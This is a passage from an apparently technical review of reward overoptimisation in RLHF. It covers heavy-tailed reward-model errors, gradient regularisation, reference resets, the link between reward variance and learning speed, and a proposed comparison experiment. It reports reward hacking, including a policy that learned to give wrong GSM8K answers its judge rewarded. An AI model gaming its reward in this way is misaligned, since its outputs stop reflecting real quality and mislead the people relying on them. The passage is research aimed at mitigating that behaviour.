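Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true quality are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Similarly, Gui and colleagues found that for best-of-N with bounded true quality, normally distributed errors allow quality to keep rising, while heavy-tailed errors eventually return it to the average of a random response.

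But they also showed that normal errors can push quality below that average if poor responses have the most variable errors. In one of their simulations, best-of-N failed this way even though the reward model ranked up to 82.8% of pairs correctly. Uncertainty penalties are best suited to such cases, if they identify the responses with variable errors.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether heavy tails occur in practice. Scores for text sampled from a language model looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Giving the highest-scoring sequence a 1% probability would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This is reassuring about those two models, but the positive result requires errors to be independent of quality, and the errors of real reward models probably are not.

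Changing the reward can remove the problem of heavy-tailed errors, which a KL penalty cannot do. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward is enough. Ridge regression is not enough, because scaling down a heavy-tailed error leaves it heavy-tailed. Truncation works only if it removes every direction that causes the extreme errors.

### Gradient regularisation

Another way to constrain the policy is to keep it away from narrow peaks in the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtract a multiple of the squared gradient of the policy's average reward:

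$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $J(\theta)$ for its average proxy reward. They argue that if true quality changes smoothly between similar responses, a sharp peak in the proxy reward must be partly false. They calculate the gradient twice, the second time after a small step along the first gradient. In their mathematics runs, the second calculation lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by only about 1%.

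Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. The table gives their results with Qwen 2.5 models. The first three rows show win rates on general instructions, and the others show accuracy on GSM8K.

| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
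| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, exact check, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, exact check, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | | 75.7% |

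GPT-4.1-Nano provided the training preferences for the instruction tasks and also judged the results, so the policies may have learned preferences specific to that model. The GSM8K results with a model as judge are stronger evidence, because the final test checked the policy's answers against the correct ones. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to give wrong answers that its judge rewarded, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

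In a separate experiment on Reddit summaries, Ackermann and colleagues compared methods at matched KL divergence. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, reference resets reached a higher gold reward than an ordinary KL penalty of any strength. Constraining the policy can therefore have benefits beyond those of early stopping, although this comparison did not include explicit gradient regularisation.

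None of these experiments included an ensemble or an uncertainty penalty on the reward. The two approaches may also address different errors. In the two-direction example the reward is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere. If the policy's parameters only shift its average features, $\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$ is constant, so penalising it has no effect on the false weight. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong.

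### Why a more accurate reward can teach more slowly

Regularisation often makes responses' scores more alike, which can slow reinforcement learning. If the policy's likely responses all have almost the same reward, the gradient barely shifts the policy towards any of them. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a fixed improvement is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the reward among the starting policy's responses to a prompt. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

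High accuracy does not prevent low reward variance, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. To show this, Razin and colleagues moved the scores of their ground truth reward closer together without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained reward models. It improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did.

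Across the five trained reward models and this compressed version of the ground truth, the variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts. Accuracy on the starting policy's responses correlated at −0.28 with that gain, partly because the comparison included a reward built to be accurate and slow.

High variance was an advantage only early in training. For the first couple of passes, one proxy reward improved the policy faster than the ground truth reward did, but with longer training, true reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

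In the example with comparisons from another model, truncation lowers the variance of the reward across the reference model's responses from 1.5 to 0.5. An experimenter who trained a policy on each reward for the same short time might see less progress with truncation and conclude that it harms the policy. If the policy trained on the unregularised reward had already begun to overoptimise, the experimenter might instead conclude that truncation had prevented a decline when it had only delayed it.

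Plotting true reward against KL divergence helps distinguish slower learning from a better reward. Multiplying the truncated reward by $\sqrt3$ would restore its variance but also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Best-of-N involves no policy training, so it cannot reveal slow learning.

### The experiment still missing

No published experiment appears to have compared truncation, ensembles and uncertainty penalties using the same comparisons, the same policy and the same amount of optimisation. A fair test would need at least seven reward models:

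- an ordinary one
- one with weakly determined directions truncated
- one with the same number of random directions removed
- one trained with a ridge penalty
- an ensemble of five
- one with a standard-error penalty
- a larger single model that uses as much computation as the ensemble

The random directions would show whether eigenvalues are a useful guide or any reduction in dimension helps. The larger model matters because Gao and colleagues found that size alone reduces overoptimisation. Each method should also get the same number of tuning attempts, on prompts not used in the final test.

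The experimenter would train policies at several KL penalties, continue until true quality fell in the ordinary runs, and compare the methods at equal KL divergence and at equal computation. Checkable answers and blind human ratings should be used to measure final quality, with a gold reward model from another family used to estimate quality at intermediate points. Measuring how far each policy moved along the weakly determined directions would directly test the proposed cause.

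The test should be run twice, once with comparisons from the starting policy and once with comparisons from a different model. If weakly determined directions cause much of the harm, truncation should help more in the second run, where the policy can easily move along directions that the comparisons barely cover. The data should also include a rare harmful trait with a few correct labels, because truncation may remove the only part of the reward model that penalises it.

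Testing seven reward models with four KL penalties, three random seeds and two sources of comparisons requires 168 training runs. Detecting a 3-percentage-point difference between two win rates near 50% takes about 4,400 prompts per method, or fewer if the analysis pairs results on the same prompts. Using small policies would let more research groups run the experiment, but the result might not hold for larger policies.
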